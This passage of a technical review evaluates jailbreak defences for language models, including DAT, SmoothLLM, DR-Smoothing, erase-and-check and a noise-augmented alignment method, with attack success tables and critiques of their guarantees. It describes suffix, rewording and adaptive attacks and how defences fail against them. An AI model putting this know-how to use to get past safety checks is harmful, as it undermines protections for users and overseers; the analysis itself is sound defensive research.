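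The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 100 types of harmful request. Suffix attacks append an optimised string of characters, rewording attacks use another language model to rephrase the request, and random attacks try many variations. MixAT, from 2025, trains on both text attacks and embedding changes. The "any" column also counts a fifth attack, which repeats the original request. The last column is a score for answering harmless requests.

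| Model and training | Suffix | Rewording | Random | Diffusion prompts | Any | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without δ | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
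| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Continuous training | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT has by far the lowest rate in the "any" column, but almost all of its lead comes from the diffusion prompts, and the same method generated DAT's training prompts. Without that attack, MixAT would do about as well as DAT on Qwen. On Llama, the remaining attacks together would succeed on 8% to 18% of requests with DAT and 4% to 10% with MixAT. The main comparison also leaves out translation and changes of tense, the two weaknesses that motivate the paper.

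Some evidence suggests that the diffusion prompts matter beyond this one test. Prompts written for one model often worked on others, including models with defences, which suggests that they exploit a shared weakness. Training on 16 different prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective left the model much less robust, so the improvement does not come from the number of prompts alone.

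Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. If the loss lies between −M and M, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most τ in total variation, then

| average robust loss on real prompts − average robust loss on diffusion prompts | ≤ 2Mτ.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Nobody has measured τ for real prompts. The theorem also does not cover the prompts DAT trains on, because DAT keeps only the best 1.6%. The probability that a prompt belongs to this group is 1.6% before the selection and 100% after it, a difference of 98.4 percentage points. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, the bound for the selected prompts would be 1.97M, close to the maximum possible difference of 2M between two averages that lie between −M and M.

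DAT therefore covers more of the prompt distribution than earlier training, but it gives no Wasserstein certificate. It doesn't define a ball of distributions within a transport budget or give an upper bound on the loss over such a ball. "Distributional" in its name refers to sampling one distribution more thoroughly.

### The assumption behind SmoothLLM

In 2023, Robey and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to prompts in a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on every copy. If most responses are refusals, it returns one of the refusals.

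The defence's guarantee assumes that the adversarial suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change. Suppose that a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and that the defence changes 24 at random in each copy of the prompt. On average, ten of the changes fall in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 97.8%. If the suffix is 6-unstable, the attack fails on each copy with at least that probability, and a vote over ten copies almost certainly defeats it.

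The guarantee from Gaussian smoothing for images covers every attack within the certified radius, including one designed to survive the noise, whereas the proof for SmoothLLM covers only attacks that fail once enough of their characters are changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with seven billion parameters. The success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. For one combination of model, attack and type of change, they fitted the curve

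success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

At k = 6 this gives 4.4%, and the figure never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee for one copy in the example above drops from 97.8% to 92.9%.

The original assumption implies more protection than the measurements support, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative. Their version is more realistic, but ε now has to be estimated from data, which creates a problem for the vote. The definition applies to each suffix separately, whereas the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive every change and the rest survive none. The average success rate is 5%, and the vote fails on 5% of suffixes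 however many copies it uses. If every suffix instead had a 5% chance of succeeding on each copy, the formula would give a failure rate of about three in a million for ten copies.

The new guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who looks for prompts that still work after random changes could make the true ε much higher than the measured one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

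### Smoothing defences from 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their defence, DR-Smoothing, randomly damages each copy of the prompt, then corrects its spelling, paraphrases it, translates it or makes a similar change before passing it to the language model. This makes the copies easier to understand, which helps with harmless requests.

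The guarantee in the title is a condition on the vote. If each of N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √( log(1/ε) / (2N) ),

the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, each copy has to lead to a refusal 88.7% of the time. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that about 70% is enough.

The theorem does not establish whether a given attack meets the condition. Lin and colleagues assume that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the amount of damage, at a rate L that they call a Lipschitz constant, although a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change and their argument needs a minimum. An attack that keeps working on damaged and repaired prompts violates the assumption.

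The experiments show how much this depends on the attack. The table gives attack success rates against Vicuna, an open model with seven billion parameters. The adaptive attack rewords requests while testing them against the defended model. The last column gives the model's accuracy on a test of following ordinary instructions.

| Defence | Suffix | Rewording | Combined strategies | Adaptive rewording | Instructions |
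|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | not given | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM stops most suffix attacks but only about half of the reworded requests. Changing a few characters breaks an optimised suffix but leaves a reworded request readable. DR-Smoothing, which is described as guaranteed, does better, but 38% of the attacks that combine several strategies still succeed against it. Lin and colleagues ran no gradient-based adaptive attack, because the defence cannot be differentiated. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients to break some image defences that also could not be differentiated.

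Erase-and-check gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of attacks. It deletes different sets of tokens from the prompt and runs a safety filter on each remaining text. If the attacker only added a limited number of tokens, one of the checked texts is the original request, so the attack cannot hide a request that the filter would have caught without the added tokens. The guarantee does not cover rewording. The many checks also produce false alarms, which is consistent with the method's low score for following instructions.

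Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a certificate closer to those for images. Their defence hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt, leaves the fixed template around them intact, and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. They also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from partial text. The proof assumes only that the attacker changes at most R tokens of the user's text and none of the template, so it doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is.

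If a copy contains none of the changed tokens, the model's input is the same as it would have been without the attack. Let s be the share of such copies. The attacker can influence only the remaining 1 − s, so the leading answer can lose at most that share of the votes and its rival can gain at most as much. The leading answer therefore still wins if its original lead is greater than 2(1 − s).

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use a weaker one, a lead greater than 1 − 2s. The difference invalidates their main results. In the setting they recommend, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If that token makes the model give the wrong answer wherever it appears, the wrong answer wins the vote. This setting therefore cannot certify robustness to even one changed token, yet the paper reports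 an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against suffix attacks.

The correct condition can certify a radius above zero only if each copy keeps less than half of the tokens. With 10% kept and a unanimous vote, the radius is at most six tokens, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. With 10% kept, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test is 34.2%, about half its accuracy with 90% kept.

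The paper also reports that the defence reduced the success of suffix attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% of the tokens kept. This measurement does not depend on the faulty theorem, but the paper's numbers need checking. For example, the text gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, while the table lists 62.1% as the accuracy and 4.2 as the radius.

Even with the correct condition, the certificate would cover few jailbreaks. The proof compares texts of equal length, so it applies to replaced tokens but not to an added suffix. A paraphrase can replace nearly every token in a request, far more than six. And as with images, giving the same answer can be wrong, since replacing a few words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one that the model should answer.
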